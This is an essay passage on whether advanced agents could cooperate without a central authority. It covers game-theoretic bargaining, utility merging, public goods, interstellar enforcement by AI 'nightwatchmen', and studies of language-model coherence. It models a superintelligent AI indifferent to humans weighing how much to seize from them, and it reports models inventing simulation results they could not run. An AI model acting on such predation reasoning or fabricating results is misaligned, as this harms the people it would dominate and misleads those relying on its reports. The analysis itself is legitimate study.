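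With these numbers, a peaceful agreement is possible if Ann's chance of winning falls no lower than 0.5 in the next round. So rivals can stay at peace through a gradual change that would lead to war if it happened all at once. This should worry defenders of the strong claim, because a mind that can redesign itself might gain power very quickly.

A mathematical contract could help if it held property that Bo would forfeit by breaking it, or limited how fast he could improve himself. But it would have to keep working after Bo became stronger, when he might be able to seize the computers running it. An enforcer that stayed stronger than Bo could hold him to the agreement, which is the idea behind putting AI enforcers on space probes. Without one, Ann and Bo may fight, and the winner will control everything they had.

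### Would the strongest agent take everything?

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks what happens if an AI is far stronger than humans and doesn't care about them. The model applies equally to a powerful post-human and its weaker neighbours. Suppose the strong agent can take everything its neighbours have, which gives it 10 now. They then stop producing much, and it gets only 2 in each later round. If it takes part of their output instead, they keep working and it gets 6 in every round. Taking part is at least as good when

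6 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ / (1 − δ),

or when δ is at least 1/2. If δ is 0.9, it is worth 60, and taking everything is worth 28. A patient agent therefore takxes its neighbours instead of ruining them. It might even accept a fixed limit on its share, because they would produce more if they trusted it not to take the rest.

If the neighbours can move some of their production to a rival's territory, competition between strong agents limits what each can take. In Thompson's hardest case, the strong agent has only one chance to take anything. The neighbours can then choose to produce only what they need to survive. The strong agent can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so if it is patient enough, it pays for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when the weak cannot punish the strong agent, they cannot leave, and the strong agent is impatient.

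This is too optimistic, because Thompson assumes that taking everything leaves the strong agent with less income later. If it could seize its neighbours' mines and run them itself for 8 a round, it would gain more by taking everything, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even an agent that is better at every task would gain by leaving some of the work to others. That may be true of their labour, but the strong agent might have better uses for the land and energy that keep them alive. The advance payments also depend on the strong agent being unable to force its neighbours to work.

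Even if Thompson is right about predation, the argument counts against the claim that post-humans can cooperate without a central authority. Thompson's "rational autocrat" taxes everyone within its reach, whether or not they agreed, so it is a central authority.

### Merging by consent

Ann and Bo could avoid both war and taxation by combining into one agent. In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer engineer, suggested that AI systems might cooperate by merging their utility functions. Ann and Bo would design a successor, check its code, give it everything they own and stop acting separately.

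The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 what such a successor would have to want. Suppose Ann, Bo and the successor are all coherent and use the same probabilities, and whenever Ann and Bo are both indifferent between two prospects, the successor is too. Its utility function must then be

U = w_A · u_A + w_B · u_B + c,

where w_A and w_B are fixed weights and c is a constant. If the successor also prefers whatever both of them prefer, it can give positive weight to both.

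The successor's valuation of a prospect can depend only on Ann's and Bo's expected utilities for it. If a fair coin decides between two prospects, Ann's expected utility for the flip is the average of her expected utilities for the two prospects, and the same is true of Bo. The successor is coherent, so its valuation of the flip must also be the average of its valuations of the two prospects. The same holds for any other odds, with the averages weighted to match. Only a weighted sum of Ann's and Bo's expected utilities, plus a constant, meets this condition.

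Suppose plan X gives Ann 6 and Bo 0, plan Y gives Ann 0 and Bo 6, and plan Z gives each 2. A successor that always chose Z because it was equal would leave both worse off than one that tossed a coin between X and Y, which gives each 3 on average. A successor that maximizes a weighted sum of their payoffs never picks Z, because if the weights add up to 1, at least one of X and Y scores 3 or more, while Z scores 2.

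Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so Ann and Bo still have to bargain over them. If the successor controlled both moves in their Prisoner's Dilemma and Ann's weight was above 0.6, it would give her 5 and Bo 0. Bo gets 1 without a merger, so he would refuse. Any weight for Ann between 0.4 and 0.6 gives them 3 each. They would also need to learn each other's utility functions, and each might have a reason to misreport their own.

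### When the merging agents disagree about facts

If Ann and Bo start from different priors, fixed weights are no longer the best they can do. Critch (2017), in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an efficient successor multiplies each party's weight by the probability which that party's beliefs gave to what has happened. After the successor observes E, the weights are in the ratio

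w_A · P_A(E) : w_B · P_B(E).

Suppose Ann thinks the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.7 and Bo thinks it is 0.3, and their successor will have $100 to divide between them. An even split would give each of them $50. Under Critch's rule with equal starting weights, rain raises Ann's weight to 0.7 and dry weather raises Bo's to 0.7. If utility is proportional to money, the successor gives all $100 to whoever has the larger weight. Each expects $70 because of the same disagreement that let a bookmaker profit from them, so both prefer this rule to an even split.

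If the forecasts stay the same and it rains three days in a row, Ann's weight reaches 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027), or about 93%. Bo might still believe his forecasts were right and he was unlucky, and he would want his property back. A merger therefore has to be irreversible, or Ann and Bo will need some other way to hold each other to it. This problem doesn't arise with a common prior, because both would give every outcome the same probability and their weights would never change.

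### Does a merger refute the claim?

If every agent freely agreed to merge, the resulting agent would be consistent with the claim that no central authority is needed, because it would impose nothing on anyone who had refused. But the claim also describes separate agents who write contracts and take disputes to local arbitrators, and a complete merger would leave no separate agents to do this. If merging is the best deal available to rational agents, contracts and local arbitration would be a stage on the way to a single agent.

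Partial mergers are a more serious problem. Suppose ten equal agents together own resources worth 1, and nine of them merge. If the chance of winning a war is proportional to resources, and each side would lose 0.05 by fighting, whoever won, the tenth agent can expect only 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 from a war. The merged agent can therefore demand half of what the tenth owns, or offer it a place in the merger on equally poor terms. The tenth would accept, but mainly because of the threat. Agents created after the merger would have no say.

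Agents could limit these dangers by pooling only the resources they need for a project, as people do in a company. They would still need contracts and arbitrators for everything else.

### Goods that everyone gets whether or not they pay

Agents might want a central authority to pay for public goods, which benefit people whether or not they contributed. Carla can refuse to help a trader who hasn't paid her fee, but a defence that keeps an invader out of a region protects everyone there. Liberty Matters notes that Molinari expected protection agencies to provide such a defence together, and overlooked each agency's incentive to let the others pay.

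Suppose there are 1,000 agents, and each dollar spent on defence is worth one cent to every agent. If they all spend a dollar, each gets $10 of value. But Ann, one of the agents, gets only one cent from her own dollar, so she is 99 cents better off keeping it, whatever the others do. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 players, and keeping the dollar is still Ann's best choice even if she understands the dilemma perfectly.

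Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the same reasoning to goods that people value for moral reasons. In its example, a million people each own a galaxy, which they can fill with either simulations of themselves or flourishing civilisations that everyone values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of civilisations. If everyone chose civilisations, each person would be 1,000 times better off by their own standards than if everyone chose simulations. But each would do better still by choosing simulations while everyone else chose civilisations.

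Forethought considers conditional pledges, also called assurance contracts. In the simplest version, everyone pays if everyone signs, and otherwise nobody pays. No agent can free-ride, because the project fails without their signature, so each has a strong reason to sign. But a single refusal stops the project. If each of 1,000 agents is 99.9% likely to sign, the chance that all of them sign is only about 37%. With a million agents, it is practically zero.

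A pledge that needs only 90% of the agents to sign is less fragile, but it brings back free riding. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 agents must sign, and each signatory then pays a dollar. Ann gains $8 by signing if exactly 899 others sign, since her signature secures $9 of value for $1. If 900 or more others sign, she wastes a dollar. In Forethought's model, the extra money buys nothing useful. She is indifferent when

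8 · P(exactly 899 others sign) = P(at least 900 others sign).

In one equilibrium, every agent signs with the same probability, about 89.5%, and the pledge succeeds about 33% of the time. Nobody signing is also an equilibrium.

Whether larger numbers help depends on what else changes. If a dollar of spending is still worth one cent to each agent, more agents mean a larger total benefit, and success becomes more likely. If the benefit to each agent stays the same, success becomes less likely, because Ann's signature is less likely to decide the outcome. Forethought's equation gives these approximate chances of success:

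| Number of agents | Each dollar spent is worth one cent to each agent | Success is worth $9 to each agent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 0.05% |

If 100 agents each value a dollar of spending at one cent, 90 payments of $1 would be worth only 90 cents to each agent, so nobody signs. The pledge can succeed when the gains are very large. Forethought finds a 99% chance of success with 100 million agents if each values a dollar of spending at a tenth of a cent. If each values it at a thousandth of a cent, success would still be worth $900 to each agent for a payment of $1, but the pledge almost always fails. Forethought puts the chance of success at 0.001%, although its equation yields about 0.1%.

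Perfect reasoners could improve on these odds by drawing lots to choose exactly 900 signatories, each of whom would know that the project would fail without them. Forethought agrees that pledges might work among perfectly rational agents whose preferences others could read. But it points out that Ann might change her goals beforehand so that she no longer valued the project. Whoever designed the pledge would then leave her out, expecting her to refuse, and she would benefit without contributing. The designer could prevent this by committing to include everyone who had ever valued the project, but then Ann and the designer would race to commit first.

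Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. A promise to compensate signatories if the pledge fails makes signing slightly more attractive, but agents can still hope that others will pay instead. Matching donations need an outside source of money. Evidential reasoners might contribute if they thought enough others would choose as they did, but agents who reasoned differently would not.

Agents could also shun anyone who refused to contribute. Forethought thinks social pressure works best in communities of hundreds or thousands. Post-humans with better records might make it work in larger ones. But a network that could make everyone pay for defence this way could also make them pay for other things, which was Cowen's original worry.

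Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely under governments that can tax people to fund goods they vote for, though it is unsure what people will value in the long run. Such governments would be hard to create by consent alone. Each agent would prefer to be exempt while the others pay, so an agreement to create a government has the same free-rider problem as a pledge to pay for defence. A dominant agency could avoid this problem by taxing agents without their consent.

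## Does local enforcement work between distant star systems?

A dominant agency can tax people only if it can reach them. Nothing travels faster than light, so if post-humans settled other stars, a government on Earth could not respond to events there for years, or to events in another galaxy for millions of years. Distance might therefore protect the anarchy that the strong claim describes, but it would also slow the retaliation that keeps agreements going without a state.

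### Would scattered post-humans fight?

In a 2018 article for Nautilus, Torres, who studies threats to human survival, predicts that settlers on different worlds would evolve apart and redesign their bodies and minds until they could hardly understand one another. Each group would arm itself in case its neighbours were hostile, and the neighbours would see this as preparation for an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even when everyone wants peace.

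Torres thinks Hobbes's remedy, a sovereign who enforces peace, could not work between distant stars. Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to get there, and news of its arrival would take another 20 to come back. Torres also doubts that the threat of retaliation would prevent attacks. With billions of species in space, a victim might not know whom to strike back at, and anyone who feared a future attack would have a reason to strike first.

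John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) reconstructs the longer academic version of this argument. Danaher thinks the argument shows that settlers could not rule out a catastrophic war, which is much weaker than showing that one is likely. He suspects that isolation would make war less likely, because colonies 200 light-years apart would not compete for the same resources.

Milan Ćirković replied to Torres with three arguments in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. First, aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection, which post-biological beings would leave behind. Second, defenders would have an enormous advantage over an army that had to cross interstellar space, and could destroy anything worth stealing before they lost it. Third, resources would be abundant, since billions of undefended stars would remain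 even if post-humans settled 99% of those in the galaxy.

None of these arguments relies on contracts. Ćirković describes agents that have little reason to fight, whether or not they can keep an agreement, so even if he is right about war, his reply does not support the strong claim.

Ćirković's argument about motives is the weakest of the three. The two countries that fought over a territory had no inherited aggression, and fought because Ann could not tell how strong Bo's army was. Ćirković accepts that differences in goals could still cause conflict, but says that anyone who expects them to cause wars has to show that they would. His other two arguments are better. In the territory example, war was worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to a strong Bo. If Ann could destroy three-quarters of the territory's value before losing it, war would be worth only 0.7 × 0.25 − 0.1, or about 0.08.

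Strong defences would not help against someone who could destroy everyone without leaving home. Ćirković considers galaxy-destroying weapons an unreasonable speculation, since pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy would release. Physicists have also discussed vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which a disturbance in one place would start a bubble of destruction that spreads at the speed of light. Ćirković calls this pure speculation too, but Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it deliberately.

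Ćirković also accuses Torres of treating very different distances alike. He considers delays of hours within the Solar System trivial and compares delays of years or decades between nearby stars to those ancient empires faced, especially for long-lived beings. He thinks only delays of millennia or more would have the effects Torres fears. Forethought is less optimistic, noting that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months. Crawford (2022), in *Brightening the Skies*, agrees that anarchic expansion would be dangerous, but proposes a federal government for the planets of the Solar System, where delays are short.

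### How delay weakens retaliation

Suppose Ann lives in the Milky Way and Bo lives in the Andromeda galaxy, about two million light-years away. Forethought describes a trade that parties this far apart might want to make. Ann uses some of her computers to run happy minds, which Bo values wherever they are, and Bo uses some of his to run copies of Ann. Neither has to send the other anything. We can treat each year of this trade as one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

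If Bo cheats, Ann will go on cooperating until she finds out. Suppose this takes k years. Bo gets 5 in each of those years and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5(1 + δ + … + δ^(k−1)) + δ^k + δ^(k+1) + … = (5 − 4δ^k) / (1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is worth 3 / (1 − δ). Bo therefore keeps it only if 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 1/2.

When k is 1, this is the usual threshold for permanent retaliation. When k is two million, δ has to be at least 0.99999965, so Bo's yearly discount rate, 1 − δ, must be below about 3.5 in ten million.

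Bo starts to lose as soon as Ann stops running the happy minds, because he values them for their own sake. If he instead has to receive what she provides, such as scientific discoveries, the delay counts twice, because the discoveries she sent before learning of his cheating will keep reaching him for two million years after she stops. The condition then becomes δ^(2k) ≥ 1/2, which roughly halves the highest discount rate at which he stays honest.

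| Partner's distance | Highest yearly discount rate, delay one way | Highest yearly discount rate, delay both ways |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon Eridani, 10.5 light-years | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Gliese 581, 20.4 light-years | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Across the Milky Way, about 100,000 light-years | 7 in a million | 3.5 in a million |
| Andromeda, about 2 million light-years | 3.5 in ten million | 1.7 in ten million |

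These figures support Ćirković's distinction. Agents with fairly ordinary patience could keep agreements with agents at the nearest stars, but agreements between galaxies require extraordinary patience.

Patience alone might not be enough, because the discount rate includes the risk that the agreement will end for some other reason. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity's future this century, or roughly one in a million a year. If Bo faced only this risk and was otherwise perfectly patient, he would still cheat Ann, because his discount rate would be about three times too high. A civilisation spread over many stars should be much safer from natural disasters, but Bo also has to consider the chance that Ann's successors will want something else.

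If Bo does not discount at all and the agreement can never end, his total is infinite whether he cheats or not, so he has to compare averages. Cheating brings him 5 a year for two million years, but his average over an endless future is 1, which is less than the 3 he gets by being honest. The same is true for any finite delay.

This no longer holds if the agreement has a known end. In about 150 billion years, according to *AGI and Lock-in*, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. Andromeda will still be reachable, but an agreement with a galaxy outside that group would have a last year. If T years remain, Bo doesn't discount future gains, and Ann would respond to cheating after k years, then Bo gets 3T by staying honest and 5k + (T − k) by cheating now. Bo gains more by cheating once fewer than 2k years remain, and the backward reasoning that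 undid the agreement of 1,000 rounds applies here too.

Delay also harms Ann if Bo cheats, because she gets 0 a year for two million years before she can respond. Even then, she may not be able to tell that he cheated because, as Forethought points out, computers running copies of Ann might look the same from space as computers running something else. Dividing a trade into small parts would reduce her risk, but if the parties took turns to send 100 parts each, the exchange would take 400 million years.

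Bo's neighbours could punish him much sooner. If they shunned anyone who cheated a distant partner, he would have a reason to be honest that did not depend on Ann. They could sustain such a rule among themselves, but they could equally well sustain one that ignored distant victims. They would also have a reason to switch, since they would lose Bo's trade by shunning him, mainly for Ann's benefit. Ann would not learn that they had dropped the rule until two million years later.

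### An enforcer on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed putting an enforcer, which it calls a nightwatchman, where the cheating would happen. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts. The proposal gives delay as one reason not to rely on punishment after the fact. Another is that punishing a distant aggressor would take a lot of resources, so those in nearby galaxies would rather strengthen their own defences and leave the punishment to someone else.

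The proposal mainly targets three harms that one star system could inflict despite everyone else's defences. Settlers might waste enormous resources racing rivals to claim territory. They might set off a catastrophe such as vacuum decay, which would leave nobody to punish them. Or they might create suffering on a far larger scale than factory farming, while their defences kept everyone else from stopping it.

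Even a tiny risk per star system becomes serious when there are enough systems. Jordan Stone's *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026) quotes Ord's observation that a civilisation with 100 billion settled systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. If each system had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing a catastrophe that destroyed all the others, we should expect about 100 potential catastrophes a century, any one of which would be sufficient.

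Stone considers a decentralised solution in which civilisations agree to limit the resources each may own and jointly contain any that exceeds the limit. Everyone would have an interest in doing this, but Stone expects it to fail because, among billions of civilisations with different goals, some would reject the limit and pool their resources.

Forethought would instead require every probe that leaves the Solar System to carry a nightwatchman, an AI far more capable than people. Each nightwatchman would have the following powers:

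- It would stay strong enough that nobody in its star system could overpower it, which might mean monitoring industry and the creation of new AIs.
- It would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman.
- It would prevent whatever the common code prohibits, and might inspect how people use their computers.
- It would enforce contracts with other star systems if the parties asked it to.
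- It might collect taxes for public goods.

If the contract service worked, it would solve Ann and Bo's problem. A nightwatchman machine in Andromeda could take 3 from Bo whenever he cheated, so he would cooperate no matter how impatient he was. Ann would not need to threaten him, but she would need to trust that a machine two million light-years away was still enforcing the contract.

Local enforcement would need to be in place from each colony's founding and almost never fail. Forethought warns that a colony founded without a nightwatchman might outrun or overpower one that arrived later. It also wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. It imagines billions of galaxies with millions of inhabited star systems each, or at least 10¹⁵ systems in total, so each nightwatchman would need less than a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of ever failing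 dangerously.

Forethought admits several drawbacks. Settlers could be stuck with a bad code forever, while a code that was easy to change might let dangerous actors remove its protections. The surveillance would conflict with some ideas of freedom and privacy. A nightwatchman could switch itself off once its galaxy had lost contact with the others, but then it would no longer prevent local suffering.

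Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a hidden flaw. If everyone uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen are flawed. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to about 63%, but each flaw affects only 1% of star systems. Variety is better if a flaw harms only the systems that have it, and much worse if a single rogue system can destroy the rest.

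Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow code. This condition is right but very demanding, since nobody could correct a nightwatchman that turned out to have other goals.

### Is this a central authority?

The nightwatchmen would resemble local arbitrators in that they would be separate machines, and those in different galaxies could not consult one another in time to decide a case. But Ann and Bo choose Carla, and she has no general power over anyone else. A nightwatchman would rule everyone in its star system, including people born long after the settlers left. Moving to another system would not help, because the nightwatchman there would have the same code.

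A country with a judge in every town still has one legal system, and the nightwatchmen would have even more in common than those judges because they would all run the same program. Whoever chose that program would in effect have decided every later case in advance. The proposal also lets "legitimate authorities" change the code, for instance after everyone votes to ban something new. This would create a lasting central authority, though its messages would eventually stop reaching the most distant settlements.

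The nightwatchmen together are therefore a central authority in every way that matters to the strong claim, even if no single machine governs them all. They would also need an ordinary central authority to get started, since somebody has to stop probes from leaving the Solar System without a nightwatchman. The optional contract service is different because it binds only those who ask for it, and Ann and Bo might be able to build something similar themselves.

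### Enforcers that last for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that people who disagree could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise between their goals, and give those systems the power to enforce it. This could solve commitment problems, including the one that leads a declining country to attack a rising one.

Ann and Bo would do best to build their enforcer before they part, when they could both inspect it and each take a copy. If they waited until Bo was in Andromeda, Ann's enforcer would take more than two million years to reach him, and it would work only if he let it in.

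Preserving the enforcer's instructions is the easier part. Suppose each copy of an instruction has an independent 0.1% chance of damage each year, and the enforcer repairs damaged copies annually to match the majority. The chance of losing the instruction within two million years is then about 2% with five copies and about 0.007% with seven.

Keeping the enforcer's goals the same is harder, because it has to keep learning about a changing world, and what it learns might change what it wants. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing the original mind and starting a fresh copy for each difficult decision. Ann and Bo could do this with Carla, and they could also start several copies of her, tell each about the dispute in a different order, and see whether the copies agree. A fresh Carla's goals would have had no time to change, but she would also have no future fees to protect, so reputation could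 not keep her honest. Ann and Bo would have to rely on the values she had when they stored her, and on whoever presented the evidence.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a mind has drifted or just learned something. A cautious institution could avoid the problem by banning certain ideas, or even by halting philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors are especially confident that AI could keep a civilisation stable on Earth for millions of years, because this would be possible even if progress stopped. They put the probability that stability is feasible for a trillion years at 20% or more.

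Those estimates assume an institution with uncontested military and economic power. They do not apply if the enforcer controls only a deposit and Bo might grow strong enough to seize the enforcer. An enforcer that could always resist him would need power over the rest of his star system, and Bo would have to trust it not to use that power for anything else.

### Coordinating through copies

Ann and Bo might not need an enforcer if they could predict each other without waiting for messages. Before parting, they could exchange copies of themselves. Each could then run the other's copy to see how the other would act in a given situation. A civilisation could also put copies of its leaders in charge of a new colony, so both governments would tend to make the same decisions.

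Copies can support cooperation in the same ways as similarity and readable programs, but a causal reasoner would need more than a matching copy to cooperate. Bo would also want to keep his copy in a secure box so that Ann could not question it to learn the worst terms he would accept.

The main problem is drift. Even if Bo keeps sending new copies, Ann's latest one will be at least two million years out of date. Suppose Ann still follows the shared procedure, and each century there is a 0.1% chance that Bo's successors abandon it and defect from then on. Cooperating with a partner who either matches her or defects is better for Ann only while the chance of a match is above 1/3. At this rate of drift, the chance falls to 1/3 after about 110,000 years. For cooperation to be better when the copy is two million years old, the chance of drift would have to be below about 1 in 18,000 per century.

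Stone raises the possibility that advanced civilisations would converge on the same moral views, in which case much of the drift might bring them closer together. Coherence does not guarantee this, because coherent agents can have any goals. Two civilisations that agree about what is good could still each want the other to provide the resources for it.

Ann and Bo could reduce drift by staying close enough to exchange fresh copies often, but this limits how far they can spread. They could instead freeze their values and how they make decisions, or freeze only a constitution and let everything else change. Frozen leaders might eventually rule people who no longer shared any of their values, and a mistake in the frozen part would affect every colony.

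Freezing also has to bind Bo. If he secretly unfroze himself and cheated, Ann would keep relying on his old copy for two million years. Something stronger than Bo in his own star system would have to stop him.

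## Which assumptions do real agents fail?

Post-humans could freeze their values to keep an agreement only if those values were definite enough to freeze. The strong claim assumes they are, giving each agent one utility function and one set of probabilities. There is also an argument that any sufficiently capable agent would end up with both. On this argument, agents that don't maximise expected utility are open to money pumps, and capable agents would not fall for these, so they would at least act as if they maximised expected utility.

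### Must capable agents maximise expected utility?

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if it maximised expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** Given any two prospects, it prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
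- **Independence:** If it prefers X to Y, it still does when each comes with the same chance of getting some third thing instead.
- **Continuity:** If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

The argument also needs a money pump against violations of each condition, because the theorem itself doesn't concern losing money. There is still no such money pump for continuity. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of an agent that would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and the same amount to avoid a 0.001% risk. These preferences are strange, but they don't guarantee that the agent loses money.

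Completeness causes more trouble. Suppose Bo has a job near his family and gets an offer of one abroad, and he prefers neither. If he were indifferent, a $100 raise at home would make him prefer that job, but it doesn't. No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give the job abroad the same number as the job at home both with and without the raise, yet Bo prefers the job at home with the raise to the same job without it.

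A dealer could offer to swap Bo's job for the one abroad, and then swap that for his old job with $100 less pay. Bo might accept both swaps, but his preferences don't require him to. He can protect himself with a rule never to take an option that is worse than one he has already turned down. Gustafsson objected to the professor's resolute plan because it meant choosing what the professor thought was worse. If Bo looks ahead, his rule never requires him to choose something he thinks is worse, because he has no preference between the job abroad and the worse-paid job at home.

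According to Bales, the philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that no money pump establishes completeness for artificial agents. Bales suspects that one does work if the aim is only to model how such agents behave. Bo's rule seems enough to show that an agent can avoid money pumps without having a utility function. This matters for the strong claim because Nash's bargaining rule multiplies the parties' utilities and a merger adds them, and agents like Bo would have no utilities to multiply or add.

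### Would the parts of a mind sign a contract?

Defenders of the argument reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences would gain by closing them. We can think of such an agent as a committee of two, Eve and Finn, who can each veto any swap. The table shows what three options are worth to each of them.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eve** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Finn** | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Eve and Finn both prefer Y to X, but Eve ranks Z above both and Finn ranks it below both. Suppose that half the time the committee has X and can swap it for Z, which Finn vetoes. The other half of the time it has Z and can swap it for Y, which Eve vetoes. On average, the result is worth 2 to Eve and 1.5 to Finn. If they both agree in advance to give up their vetoes, the average rises to 2.5 for Eve and 2 for Finn. The committee then acts as if it ranked Y above Z and Z above X, so its preferences are complete.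 If the second offer came twice as often as the first, both would still gain if Finn gave up his veto and Eve tossed a coin to decide whether to use hers.

An agent that knew which trades were coming could plan for them and get the same benefit without permanently ranking every option, but agents seldom know this. Eve and Finn also need to agree on how often each offer will come, so even the parts of one mind may need a common prior.

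A more serious problem is that Eve will want her veto back whenever the committee has Z and can swap it for Y, so the contract works only if it binds her. A designer might be able to build such a contract into a mind, but the argument then derives coherence from the power to make binding contracts, so it can't also support the hope that coherent agents would have that power.

### Why capable agents might stay exploitable

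Bales also doubts that capable agents would avoid every money pump. Company boards face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote. Three directors who each have consistent preferences can still vote as a board for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Boards presumably keep using majority votes because the risk of exploitation is small or the benefits outweigh it.

To exploit an agent with incoherent preferences, someone has to know those preferences and have the right goods to trade. Anyone in that position could often use fraud or force instead, and coherence doesn't protect against either. Keeping preferences over finely described outcomes consistent can also take an impractical amount of computation for any agent we could build, though a logically omniscient agent could do it effortlessly. That effort might be better put into learning how financial markets work.

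Bales therefore accepts only the weaker conclusion that the threat of exploitation pushes agents towards maximising expected utility, especially in the situations they meet most often. This seems right, but it gives Ann little to rely on. Any behaviour fits some combination of probabilities and utilities, so coherence restricts behaviour only once we have fixed what the agent can care about. Even the professor who paid $60 to get back the same contract maximised expected utility if they enjoyed swapping contracts.

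### Language models that contradict themselves

Language models are the most capable artificial agents so far. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that their design makes them exploitable. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and the system outputs the most likely word or picks one at random. Suppose A and B can't both happen, and the model's probabilities reflect three views about how likely they are.

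| | Weight of this view | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **View 1** | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| **View 2** | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| **View 3** | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| **Likeliest answer** | | 30% | 40% | 30% |

The model's most likely answers are incoherent even though each view is coherent. A model that bets according to these answers will pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if A happens and $40 for a similar ticket on B, then sell a ticket on "A or B" for $30. The payouts always cancel, so it loses $40 whatever happens. A sensible forecaster would average the views, which gives coherent answers of 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B". Goldstein shows that a model's choices can be cyclic for the same reason. The model may choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with 60% probability.

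The "never" in the title is too strong. The argument applies mainly to questions a model answers in separate conversations, and Goldstein accepts that a model might be coherent within a single conversation. A model can also work out the average in writing before it answers.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked three models for the probabilities of related events, either in separate conversations or in a single one. In separate conversations, the models broke basic rules of probability in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. In a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke a rule in three of the 30 scenarios, and Gemma 4 31B in one.

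They also tested whether models update by Bayes' rule. Each model had to identify a fictional protein from up to six experiments, given the exact probabilities it needed. When models answered without reasoning first, their final probability for the correct protein was at least 30 percentage points lower than that of an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal throughout. In a harder version with no exact formula, models sometimes made up the results of simulations they could not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal there too once it could run code. So existing systems can come close to following Bayes' rule, at least within one conversation and when they are given the probabilities.

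*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measured how much money models could lose by giving inconsistent probabilities in separate conversations. The study gave 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a stock's recent returns and asked about 14 related outcomes for the next day, one per conversation. One model gave probabilities of 40% and 38.33% to two outcomes that could not both happen, but put the chance of one or the other at 81.67% instead of their sum, 78.33%. Betting against all 14 answers guaranteed a profit, which averaged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, to 20 cents for the least coherent.

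When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions at once, the guaranteed profit almost disappeared. But adding an irrelevant remark to the separate questions, such as a user's uninformed hunch that the probability was 70%, could raise it tenfold. 95% of the model's answers stayed the same when the question was repeated, so chance was not the main cause.

Copies of one model usually agree when asked the same question in the same words, so they might seem the best candidates for a common prior. But a remark that only one copy has seen can make them disagree, and a dealer could then profit from both, as the bookmaker did from Ann and Bo. Better training might reduce the problem. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes penalising a model during training by the amount a bookmaker could be sure to win from its answers.

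### Goals that nobody wrote down

Ann may not find a utility function in Bo's code that their contract can refer to. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows only that a coherent agent acts as if it had such a function. The function need not be written in the agent's code, or stored anywhere in a trained neural network.

Ann could try to work out the function from Bo's choices instead. Andrews notes that many utility functions can fit the same finite set of choices. Suppose Ann has seen Bo take $40 for certain instead of a coin toss for $100 or nothing. That choice fits a utility of √x for x dollars, but also x^0.7. If their contract requires her to compensate him fully for cancelling such a coin toss, she owes him $25 under the first function and about $37 under the second. Seeing more of his choices would narrow the range, but some clause might still depend on a choice he has never faced.

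Bo might also favour whichever reading benefits him more. Ann could fix a test when they sign, such as his answers to a list of hypothetical choices, but he would have a reason to answer strategically. They would do better to write the contract in terms of actions and payments, because Ann can verify whether Bo delivered a part without knowing what he wants. This avoids the problem for ordinary trade, but not for a merger, where the contract has to specify what Ann and Bo value so that their successor can act on it.

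Goals can also change with circumstances. Andrews describes an experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided money between two goods. Its choices averaged above 0.997 on a scale where 1 means full consistency with some utility function. But in another study, telling models to act as a biotechnology expert or an economist made their choices substantially less consistent. A group's goals can change too, for example when a democracy holds an election.

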